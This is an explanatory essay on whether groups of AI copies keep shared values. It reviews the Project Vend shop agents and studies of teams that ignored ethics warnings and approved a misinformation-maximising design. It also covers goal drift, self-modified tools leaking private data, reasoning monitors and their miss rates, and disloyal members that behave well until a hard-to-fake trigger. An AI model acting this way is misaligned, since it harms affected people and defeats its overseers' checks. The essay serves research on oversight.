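Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that the difficulty of coordinating people limits how large companies can grow. In many industries, bigger firms have an advantage because they can spread their fixed costs over more sales. But the effort of coordinating people grows faster than their number and eventually cancels out this advantage. Dai attributes much of this effort to differences in values. Managers have to audit their staff, and staff spend effort on looking good. If all the workers were AIs that reliably tried to do what the chief executive wanted, Dai argues, almost all of this effort would be unnecessary. If only output mattered, there would then be no reason not to have copies of one AI run the whole economy.

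Suppose one division of a company can make a part for $10, and another would buy it for up to $12. If the company rewards each division's managers for their own division's profit, the first division's managers may hold out for $15. The second division then goes without the part, and the company loses $2 of value. If copies of one AI ran both divisions and cared only about the whole company's profit, they could tell each other their true costs and needs, since neither would gain by lying.

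Dai's argument assumes that AIs can do the workers' jobs, that someone has aligned them with one person, and that they stay aligned while doing different work. The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument quite compelling for AIs of human ability that people can align in this way. But he thought it would fail for an economy of separate AI services, each built for its own task, because these could have principal-agent problems with one another. He also doubted that differences in values were the main problem. At the large companies where he had worked, he had found the company's plan too big and complicated to understand, but he had not felt at odds with its aims. Copies could have the same difficulty even if they were loyal.

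Dai answered that a company could let its divisions run like separate firms, with a chief executive who looked only for the rare gains from coordinating them. Shah pointed out that such divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company would lose the information that competition provides. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lost money. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger cost. Dai still had some doubt, mainly because Hanson had written that coordination can be poor even when values match perfectly. Dai had asked Hanson what other factors mattered but had received no answer.

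In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" keeps producing specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. Patel gives this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. It assumes more than Dai's argument does, because the copies must diverge and then return what they learn almost without loss. Averaging separately trained models often loses some of what they learned, though Patel also expects better methods, such as written summaries and precise edits to the parameters.

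Patel himself raises two difficulties. A firm that plans everything internally still needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. If the firm grows too large, its internal goals may diverge from market demand. Copies of one mind would have trouble noticing this because they would tend to agree with one another. Patel also expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AIs, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Copying might therefore remove conflicts among the workers while worsening their conflict with the owners.

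In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) does not assume that the members of a group of AIs will agree, even if they start out identical. He thinks differing goals would probably make the group less single-minded than one AI of equal ability, though competition among the members could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. A group may also be harder to correct. For example, if one copy gets in the others' way while starting to learn a new skill, the group's results get worse, and training may teach the copy to give up the skill. Ngo adds that part of a group's ability lies in its rules for working together, which are easier to redesign than a mind, but testing one member would not show whether those rules work.

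### Instructions, context and values

Suppose that two copies of one model handle complaints for a shop, and one of them grants many more refunds. This could happen for three reasons:

- **Different instructions.** A manager told one copy to keep customers happy and the other to protect profits.
- **Different context.** *Context* is the text a model has in front of it as it works, including the session so far. One copy may have granted a long run of refunds and be continuing the pattern.
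- **Changed values.** Further training has altered one copy's parameters, so that it favours customers over profits whatever its instructions and context.

A manager can find out why two copies behave differently by changing one thing at a time. If the difference disappears when both copies get the same instructions, the instructions caused it. If it remains, the manager can also start both copies with an empty context. Any difference that persists over many trials must come from the parameters.

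Restarting an agent with the same parameters and files clears only its context. But agents that work for weeks can't fit their full history into the context, so they save notes and load them into later sessions. A restart leaves these notes in place, and to remove them the company has to return the agent to a saved state, as in Shulman's scheme.

| What differs | Where it is kept | New session with the same files | Return to a saved state |
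|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt or job description | Remains | Goes back to the saved version |
| Context | Current session | Disappears | Disappears |
| The agent's own notes, rules and tools | Files that later sessions load | Remains | Disappears, along with anything useful in the files |
| Trained-in values | Parameters | Remains | Disappears if the change came after the save |

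Files can also hold something close to a value. If an agent writes a new aim into its own standing rules, it will pursue that aim in every later session, even though its parameters have not changed.

### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

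Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items.

But Cash was not much stricter than Claudius. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. The shop became much more successful, but Anthropic thought this might have been despite its chief executive.

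The two agents mostly shared their errors instead of correcting them, which Anthropic attributed to the shared model. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". The shop still needed supervision, and the similarity between the two agents made that supervision less useful. Dai had hoped that shared values would make supervision largely unnecessary.

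Procedures worked better. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, much as the Forest Service made its rangers follow a manual. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. Anthropic changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the sales figures how much each change contributed.

Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the model to be helpful. If so, Claudius and Cash shared a tendency to please people, which their instructions to make money only partly restrained. Restarting them would not have changed that. Better instructions did eventually reduce the unwise discounts and the nightly conversations.

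Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave $100,000 to Luna, a Claude-based agent that manages two human employees. According to Fortune (2026), each of the company's shops and cafés has a lead agent, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

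Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten. Since a reminder was enough to make Luna act, the episode suggests that it had lost context rather than changed its values, although an observer might have thought it had stopped caring about punctuality.

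### A team less careful than its members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by giving the same 12 tasks to Claude Opus 4.1 working alone and to teams made up entirely of Opus 4.1 agents. Ten tasks called for a business proposal from a consultancy, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The other two called for software. One program had to recommend news articles in a setting where false stories attracted more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, given that treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

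The teams achieved more of the business goals than the lone agent but followed ethical standards less closely. On a seven-point ethics scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the consultancy's proposals scored 2.92 points lower than the lone agent's. This was partly because the lone agent refused more often and refusals got perfect scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams gave the lone agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

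Shen and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' messages. Managers had divided the work into pieces, and an agent with a narrow piece, such as a financial projection, did not consider what the whole plan would do to people. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to these agents. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that recommended as much misinformation as possible. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

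All members of a team had the same parameters, so different trained-in values can't explain why some objected and others did not. They differed because of their roles and what they had read. Unlike the two rangers without a radio, these agents could write to one another, but many treated a warning as irrelevant to their own part of the job. A company of copies therefore needs the common aim that Dai describes, and each copy must also be able to recognise when its own work threatens that aim. Restarting the agents would not help, because they would return to the same narrow roles.

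A newer model closed most of the gap, but not on every task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap for Claude Opus 4.5 compared with Opus 4.1 was:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap between working alone and working in a team stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a gap in only some scenarios, partly because its ethics scores were already low when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 arrangements of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, and found that structure made little difference. A team of copies won't necessarily behave worse than its members, but a company can't conclude from testing one copy that the team is safe.

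### Goals that give way in long tasks

Even a single copy may stop pursuing its assigned goal as its context fills up. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required buying different shares. Each model then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change.

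For purchases, the drift score was

drift = *b* − *e*

where *b* is the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal when nobody put pressure on it, and *e* is the share it invested that way under pressure. A model that went from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2. Improvements counted as zero.

When the prompt only stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When it added that profit was their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore emissions, they drifted much less. Instructions that seem clear to the person who wrote them may therefore leave an agent a lot of room for interpretation.

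In a harder test, the models first had to pursue profit so that they could reduce emissions later, and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it had bought earlier.

Arike and colleagues found signs that their agents kept pursuing profit after the reason for it had gone because the models continued whatever pattern was already in their context. The behavior looks like that of the relief agency's northern branch with its wells, but this cause is simpler. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction did not explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with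 random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They call this evidence suggestive, and they tested only goals given in a prompt, not values acquired in training.

If a pattern in the context causes drift, an agent that hasn't drifted might start to after reading the records of one that has. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. On their own, the models held to the profit goal under pressure for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, and had it continue the run for 10 more steps.

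Although the original goal was still in the system prompt, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and generally drifted further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. After a record of 32 steps spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within 10 steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares they had inherited.

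An agent's own past can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A version that reasoned before acting switched much more reliably. How well a model obeyed the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it poorly predicted whether the model would drift.

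These findings matter for a company of copies because organisations constantly hand over unfinished work. Subliminal learning needs further training to pass a preference from one copy to another, but here drift passed to a different model that had only read the record. Starting a new session without the record should remove the drift, but it would also lose the details of the work, so a company might do better to pass on a short statement of the goal and where the work stands. Early results from a simulated emergency room suggest the effect depends heavily on the setting.

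### What a group of copies settles on

Copies that talk to one another can develop habits that none of them had alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 identical agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a single letter as a name. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a group. With ten letters to choose from, groups running on each of four models settled on one letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

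The groups chose some letters more often than others, and individual agents' preferences were not always the cause. In a game with only the letters Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, not a statistically significant preference. After one interaction its choices were still balanced on average, but after two it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

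The bias came from how the agents responded to their histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen it 85 per cent of the time. Its later partners therefore saw M more often and became more likely to choose M themselves.

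Testing fresh copies separately, as in Shulman's bribery tests, would not have revealed this bias, whether one copy was tested or a hundred. Restarting a single agent would do little, because it would soon relearn the convention from its partners. Restarting the whole group would erase the convention, but the group would often settle on the same letter again.

The agents chose a letter only to score points, so the letter is not a value. But copies in a company might settle in a similar way on how carefully to check an invoice, without anyone deciding it. Such a habit could be very easy or very hard to change. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and measured what share of the group they had to make up to convert the rest. The share ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The number of dissenters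 a company can tolerate before a habit changes may therefore depend on the habit.

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) studied something closer to values by giving agents characters with firm views on a disputed policy. Without discussion, every agent kept to its side for 20 rounds in all five models tested this way. When the agents could discuss the issue, those running on GPT-4.1 stayed in opposing groups, those on Claude Sonnet 5 stayed partly divided, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave up their assigned sides.

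This gives some support to the LessWrong commenter who expected parts that communicate to stay together. The agents were playing characters, though, so they may have abandoned a role without changing what the underlying model valued. This kind of agreement is also a drawback when a company tells one copy to argue against every plan, because talking with its colleagues may stop that copy from doing its job.

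Small changes can also add up if they go in the same direction. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared the values that simulated characters expressed in their first two conversations with those they expressed over their whole history. On the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 per cent of the characters simulated by GPT-4o drifted, and only 6.4 per cent of those simulated by Gemma-4-E4B, a small model. But the populations still moved away from the intended mix of values, because the shifts tended to go the same way, towards more emphasis on survival.

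Using more copies may not average such tendencies away. *Emergence World* (2026) ran simulated societies of ten agents with identical rules, roles and starting conditions, changing only the models. Details varied between repeated runs, but each society's broad behaviour stayed the same. Mixing models might make shared errors less common, but it would give up the common origin that hopes for a company of copies depend on.

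### Agents that rewrite their own rules

A company that cleared every copy's context each night would also lose what the copies had learned that day. Developers therefore let agents keep notes, revise their own operating rules and build tools for later use. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects safety when the parameters stay fixed. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional person whose emails, finances and health records filled 89 files. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna (unrelated to the shop manager).

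The experiment had several stages:

1. An agent did five ordinary tasks and received feedback on how well it had completed them.
2. After each task, it could change one part of its set-up: its operating rules, its handling of memory, or its tools.
3. The researchers then froze the set-up and gave the agent five new tasks, each of which it could complete safely.
4. An identical agent that had never changed its set-up did the same tasks for comparison.

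The researchers searched for safety tests that an agent would fail after changing its set-up but that its unchanged twin would pass. Across everything they tried during the search, the changed agents failed 1,105 times and the unchanged ones 833 times in 3,435 attempts each (32 and 24 per cent), a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. In the 720 tests chosen through this search, the changed agents failed 316 and the unchanged ones failed none. That zero is misleading because the tests were chosen to be ones the unchanged agents would pass.

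Agents typically failed by applying a lesson too widely. An agent that had learned to combine records from different sources for one task might do so for every task, and then send private details to someone who had no reason to see them. One agent built a tool that removed sensitive information only on request, when it should have done so by default. Changes to tools were the most dangerous, leading to failures in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for operating rules and 37 per cent for memory.

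Feedback had rewarded the agents only for completing tasks, not for completing them safely. An agent that follows a bad rule may still value privacy but not realize that the rule threatens privacy. But if it follows the rule in every later session, it will do the same damage as an agent with worse values.

Starting a new session would not help, because the agent would load the same files. Restoring the original files would remove the bad rules, but also the improvements. In the selected tests, the changed agents completed 47 per cent of the tasks and the unchanged ones 36 per cent. The company would face the same choice as the employer of the emulated auditor, but rules and tools in files are much easier to inspect and restore one by one than changes in a brain.

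Inspections still have to continue because the damage can come suddenly. In experiments on accumulated memory, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found no unsafe behaviour in any model without memory. With memory, an agent in a simulated service job stayed safe for many rounds before its safety collapsed at round 60. The researchers concluded that particular incidents could trigger such a change, so a long clean record would offer only limited reassurance.

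Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning before the model acted. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from operating rules or memory, but only 55 per cent of those that came from tools. An agent could reason harmlessly and then run a tool that leaked data. If copies share a library of tools, one faulty tool could make all of them leak data, so the company would have to test each tool before letting other copies use it.

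## An institution spread across star systems

A company that finds a fault in a shared tool can withdraw the tool from every copy the same day, but an institution with branches around other stars would wait years to hear about the fault. Even so, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that such an institution could probably keep its values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The paper assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It also assumes that the AI's builders, given enough time and effort, can learn to give it the aims they intend.

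Shulman and his co-authors cite his 2010 paper and Hanson's reply, and they grant much of Hanson's doubt. They think AGI might keep its goals in a separate part, such as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, but may instead resemble humans, whose values seem to be spread across many heuristics and habits of thought. So they ask whether an institution could keep pursuing the same goals even if some of its members changed theirs.

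### What error correction can protect

Keeping a file intact for a very long time is the easier part. When a summary, *AGI and Lock-In*, appeared on a discussion forum in October 2022, a commenter asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden started from a reported failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 errors a day per 100 billion bits. At that rate, a single bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years.

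Suppose instead that the computer keeps three copies of each bit, and once a day resets all three to the majority value. Two copies of the same bit would have to fail on the same day to cause a lasting error, but in a file this large that would still happen a million times or more. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving. Keeping all five copies at each of five separate sites, in case of earthquakes or accidents, takes 25 times the original storage. The commenter wondered whether this would weaken a civilisation against less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would need this protection.

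Those files could hold much more than a written charter. The people who wrote the Bible left only text, so nobody can ask them about a dilemma that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds that could answer such questions, either emulations of the founders or AIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

Error correction undoes accidental changes to a mind's values, but not changes made by learning. Suppose that a mind gives a weight of 0.70 to saving lives and 0.30 to digging wells, and that three computers run it side by side. If a cosmic ray changes the first weight to 0.20 on one computer, the other two outvote it. Now suppose that the mind spends a year working on wells, and ordinary learning lowers that weight to 0.65. All three computers carry out the update correctly and arrive at 0.65, so there is no error to correct,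 and error correction will now preserve the new weight.

The meaning of a goal can also change while its wording stays the same, as with the relief agency's file. Finnveden and colleagues think this kind of change may be especially hard to handle, because most goals refer to other concepts that a mind must keep revising.

### Judges, supervisors and a central interpreter

Their other methods are mostly meant to give the most power to the minds that have changed least. For a difficult or important decision, the institution can start a fresh copy of a stored mind and ask it to judge. This copy has had no chance to drift, and it learns only what it needs to know about the case. After a million years it may need to learn a lot, and whoever writes the briefing could sway the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore start many copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders,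 and let some of them decide how to brief the others. If the verdict depended on the order, the judges would probably agree that something had gone wrong.

Most decisions can't wait for the judges, so the institution would train its ordinary members to do whatever they expected the judges to recommend. Members whose jobs needed little background would often be reset to a tested state, as in Shulman's original scheme. Researchers and engineers have to learn for much longer, so copies that had spent far less time on the subject would supervise them and approve each new design. These supervisors couldn't always tell whether a choice was the best one, but they might be able to stop a catastrophic one.

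However, an inexperienced supervisor can mistake learning for drift. A supervisor that knew only about wells might report the relief agency's northern branch for switching to vaccines. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a test in which the less experienced copy is given a short, faithful summary of the other's reasoning. If that copy is then sure that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution suspects drift. The northern branch would probably pass, because a page of figures on vaccines could explain the switch. But some good reasoning may be too long to summarise faithfully, and then the supervisor has to choose between trusting a mind it can't follow and blocking an improvement.

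They also think that an institution with complicated goals should interpret them in one place. A supervisor then has two fairly narrow things to check, which are whether a member can predict the interpreters' rulings and whether it intends to follow them. The supervisor can compare the predictions with the actual rulings. A loyal member will ask for a ruling when it meets something new, while one that relied on its own version of the goals might go ahead without asking. If each branch interpreted the goals for itself, small differences might grow into serious conflicts. But a central interpreter is a single point of failure, so they would have several interpreters resolve any disagreements before anyone used a ruling.

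All of this depends on testing loyalty, and some tests are impossible to stage. A disloyal member could behave well until it saw something that is easy to recognise but almost impossible to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising members closely whenever such an input appears, and reading their internal activity. Current tools for reading language models don't justify much confidence in such readings, because a direction in the internal activity that marks misalignment in one copy can be useless in another.

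They still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no convincing objection, though they admit they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if humanity never met aliens.

### How much a vote can correct

An institution can also have several copies decide separately and follow the majority. This works well against random drift. Suppose that each of five copies has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the others, and that drifted copies vote the wrong way. The majority is wrong if at least three have drifted, which has a probability of

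10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. Now add a 2 per cent chance that something changes all five at once, such as a persuasive but mistaken argument that they have all read. The chance of a wrong majority rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8 per cent.

| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent drift only | Wrong majority, with a 2% chance that all drift together |
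|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 2.00% |

Adding copies soon removes nearly all of the independent risk, but no number of them can bring the total below 2 per cent.

Shared errors are common in today's AI. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, but at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

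Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 mathematics problems out of 330 (5.2 per cent) that all 67 models, from 21 providers, got wrong. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems. An estimate based on how strongly the errors of pairs of models were correlated gave a rate of only about 2 per cent. With just 17 such problems the true rate is uncertain, and wrong answers in mathematics are not changes in values. But Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't be used to work out how often a whole group will fail together, whatever the kind of failure.

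The voting copies show why. With the 2 per cent shared risk, any one copy has drifted 11.8 per cent of the time, and the correlation between two copies is about 0.15. Another institution could have the same figures if its copies drifted only under unusual strain, which was present 47 per cent of the time and gave each copy an independent 25 per cent chance of drifting. Five copies would then produce a wrong majority about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent under the shared risk. With 21 copies the figure would fall to 0.3 per cent, and adding more could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that larger votes still converge on the right answer if the shared influence never makes a member more likely to be wrong than right. Strain meets this condition because each copy still has a 75 per cent chance of staying loyal, whereas the persuasive argument changes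 every copy.

An institution could require more than a bare majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to choose how many votes a decision should need when wrongly accepting something does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. For example, an institution might require all five copies to agree before a weapon is used, which would lower the chance of a wrong approval from 2.8 to 2.0 per cent. But about 40 per cent of the time, some but not all of the copies would have drifted, so a drifted copy could veto a sound decision.

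Reducing the last 2 per cent requires a mind that has not been through whatever changed the others. A fresh copy of the saved original may do, provided the original doesn't have the same weakness. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai described a case in which the original does have the weakness. A civilisation has committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument for a new method that seems twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but a reasoning flaw widespread in the civilisation makes it convincing, and the civilisation ends up producing something other than pleasure.

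Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different people and AIs review it.

### How far one mind can reach

Votes and central rulings both require messages, and no message can travel faster than light. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the resulting delay with the ratio

*S* = length / (signal speed × time per step)

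Here *S* is roughly the number of steps a part completes while it waits for a signal from the far end, and is unrelated to the *s* in the earlier formulas. In a human brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres a second, and a step takes about a thousandth of a second, so *S* is about 1. A human mind acts as a whole within a few tenths of a second. Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed its thinking.

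Larger systems soon exceed that limit. The last column assumes parts that take ten steps a second, close to the pace of human thought.

| System | Time for a signal at the speed of light | Steps a part completes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Computer the size of a planet (12,000 km across) | 0.04 seconds | less than 1 |
| Shell of computers around the Sun, at Earth's distance | 11 minutes on average | about 6,600 |
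| From the Sun to Alpha Centauri | 4.4 years | 1.4 billion |
| Across the Milky Way | roughly 100,000 years | 30 trillion |

Faster parts make the ratio worse. In Sandberg's design for a shell around the Sun, components switch a trillion times a second, which makes *S* about 670 trillion.

He thinks a mind could grow beyond the limit. In the human brain, low-level systems handle most tasks quickly, and slower, higher-level ones step in when needed. A much larger mind might have many more such layers. His later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes groups of parts that stay synchronised internally and form a larger whole by exchanging messages more slowly with each other. The universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to such a civilisation, even though it would seem frozen to the individual members.

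Layers may let a very large system think as a single mind, but its parts still learn separately between messages. A brain's layers develop together in one skull, whereas a layer at Alpha Centauri would complete more than a billion steps before a message from home reached it. The difference in what the parts have learned, *d* in the earlier formula for the gap in values, could therefore be enormous. The parts' values will stay close only if learning hardly changes them, or if something nearby keeps correcting them.

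The AI researcher Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, argues that distance could limit how far a set of values can spread. Like Dai, he expects copies of an AI to avoid the conflicts of interest that limit the size of human organisations. An AI could stay in constant contact with a copy it sent away, and many minds might join into one "super-mind". But constant contact is impossible with Alpha Centauri, so the AI would have to create a successor and trust it. The AI would have no reason to send a successor that it expected to diverge. How far shared values can spread therefore depends on how well minds can align their successors and how fast the successors diverge. Millidge allows that they may not diverge at all.

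The rate of drift affects how far an institution can spread and still correct its colonies in time. In an invented example, a colony has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting each year, and the institution will accept about a 1 per cent chance that it drifts before a correction can arrive. A report and its reply can then take up to 100 years in total, so the colony can be at most 50 light-years away. Halving the rate of drift doubles this distance and, where stars are evenly spaced, brings eight times as many within reach. With no drift there is no limit. Finnveden and colleagues have this case in mind when they say that even galaxies too far apart to communicate could stay true to the same values. If two branches developed different habits and met again, they could settle the difference using rules that both had preserved from before they separated.

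The 50 light-years apply only to corrections sent from home. A colony can take the saved originals, the supervisors and the judges with it, and none of them has to wait for a message. But it can't take rulings that the central interpreters haven't made yet. Finnveden and colleagues recommend central interpretation only as far as communication allows, and a colony at Alpha Centauri would wait almost nine years for a ruling it requested. The colony would have to interpret the goals itself, using evidence that nobody at home had seen. Two identical sets of judges could both reason well and still reach conflicting rulings over time.

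A distant branch also has to learn more on its own, because in an unfamiliar system it must work out solutions that a branch close to home could ask for. The branches that are hardest to correct are therefore likely to change the most. An institution whose only goal was to outlive the Earth could avoid much of this change by settling a few neighbouring systems and staying in touch.

### Whether the rebels multiply

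Millidge's main worry about divergence is "mind cancer", in which some members of a super-mind stop working for the whole and start reproducing for themselves. He describes alignment as the super-mind's defence against it, though he says he has not worked the idea out in depth.

Finnveden and colleagues are less worried about faults that copy themselves. Biological diseases evolve because DNA and RNA are sometimes copied wrongly, and digital error correction could make such mistakes almost impossible. They accept that members with different experiences would still vary a little. Error correction can't remove that variation, so they would rely on resets and supervision to catch any variant that began to spread.

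Rebels like those the LessWrong commenter was willing to tolerate need not double every month to become a threat. Suppose that dissenters control 1 per cent of an institution's resources, and that their holdings grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. The ratio of dissenting to loyal holdings starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.01 every year. The dissenters therefore hold half of everything after

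ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 460 years

For an institution meant to last millions of years, this is almost immediate. If the dissenters start with a millionth of the resources instead of a hundredth, they need about 1,400 years, which is still short on that scale. But dissenters who control 30 per cent of the resources and grow 1 per cent a year more slowly than the rest will shrink to 1 per cent in less than 400 years.

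Dissenters might grow faster by skipping the precautions, since loyal members have to spend resources on judges, supervisors and spare copies. If this lowers loyal members' growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.8, dissenters who take no precautions will go from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 2,300 years. In the forum discussion, Finnveden suggested that stability might also be an advantage in competition. Drift could break a careless civilisation into squabbling factions, which a unified enemy would easily conquer.

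Unclaimed territory makes dissent more dangerous. If a small faction took all the new territory at the edge of a settled region, it would hold about half the total once the region's radius had grown by 26 per cent, which would double its volume. A region with a radius of 100 light-years, expanding at nearly the speed of light, would grow that much in about 26 years. News of the faction's expansion could take 200 years to cross the region. Finnveden and colleagues therefore include unauthorised space travel, along with very destructive weapons, among the few things that a dominant institution would have to prevent. Once the institution held everything within reach, rebels could grow only by taking resources from someone else.

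A loyal majority can also change the dissenters' rate of growth. If it finds and resets 2 per cent of them every year, their advantage of 1 per cent a year becomes a loss of about 1 per cent. If one loyal member in 10,000 also turns into a dissenter each year, the dissenters' share settles at about 1 per cent. An inspector who found 1 per cent dissent could not tell from that one count whether the dissenters would take over in 460 years or had stayed at 1 per cent for a million years. The inspector would need at least two counts, taken far enough apart to show a trend.

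Finnveden and colleagues think a single dominant institution could do the checking. It could build enough loyal AIs to have one watch each person and each AI it didn't trust, though they doubt it would need to go that far. Millidge describes a check that doesn't require a dominant institution. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*. Similarly, AIs with many different aims would have good reason to band together against one that wanted to turn everything into paper clips.

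Such coalitions need members of roughly equal power who can communicate well and remember how others have behaved. Communication is the hardest of these conditions to meet across light-years. Stopping any one faction from taking over also doesn't keep the members' values fixed. Either kind of check is most reliable inside a single star system, so each system needs its own loyal majority. If most members of an isolated colony have drifted, the methods meant to remove dissenters will remove the loyal members instead.

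### The price of standing still

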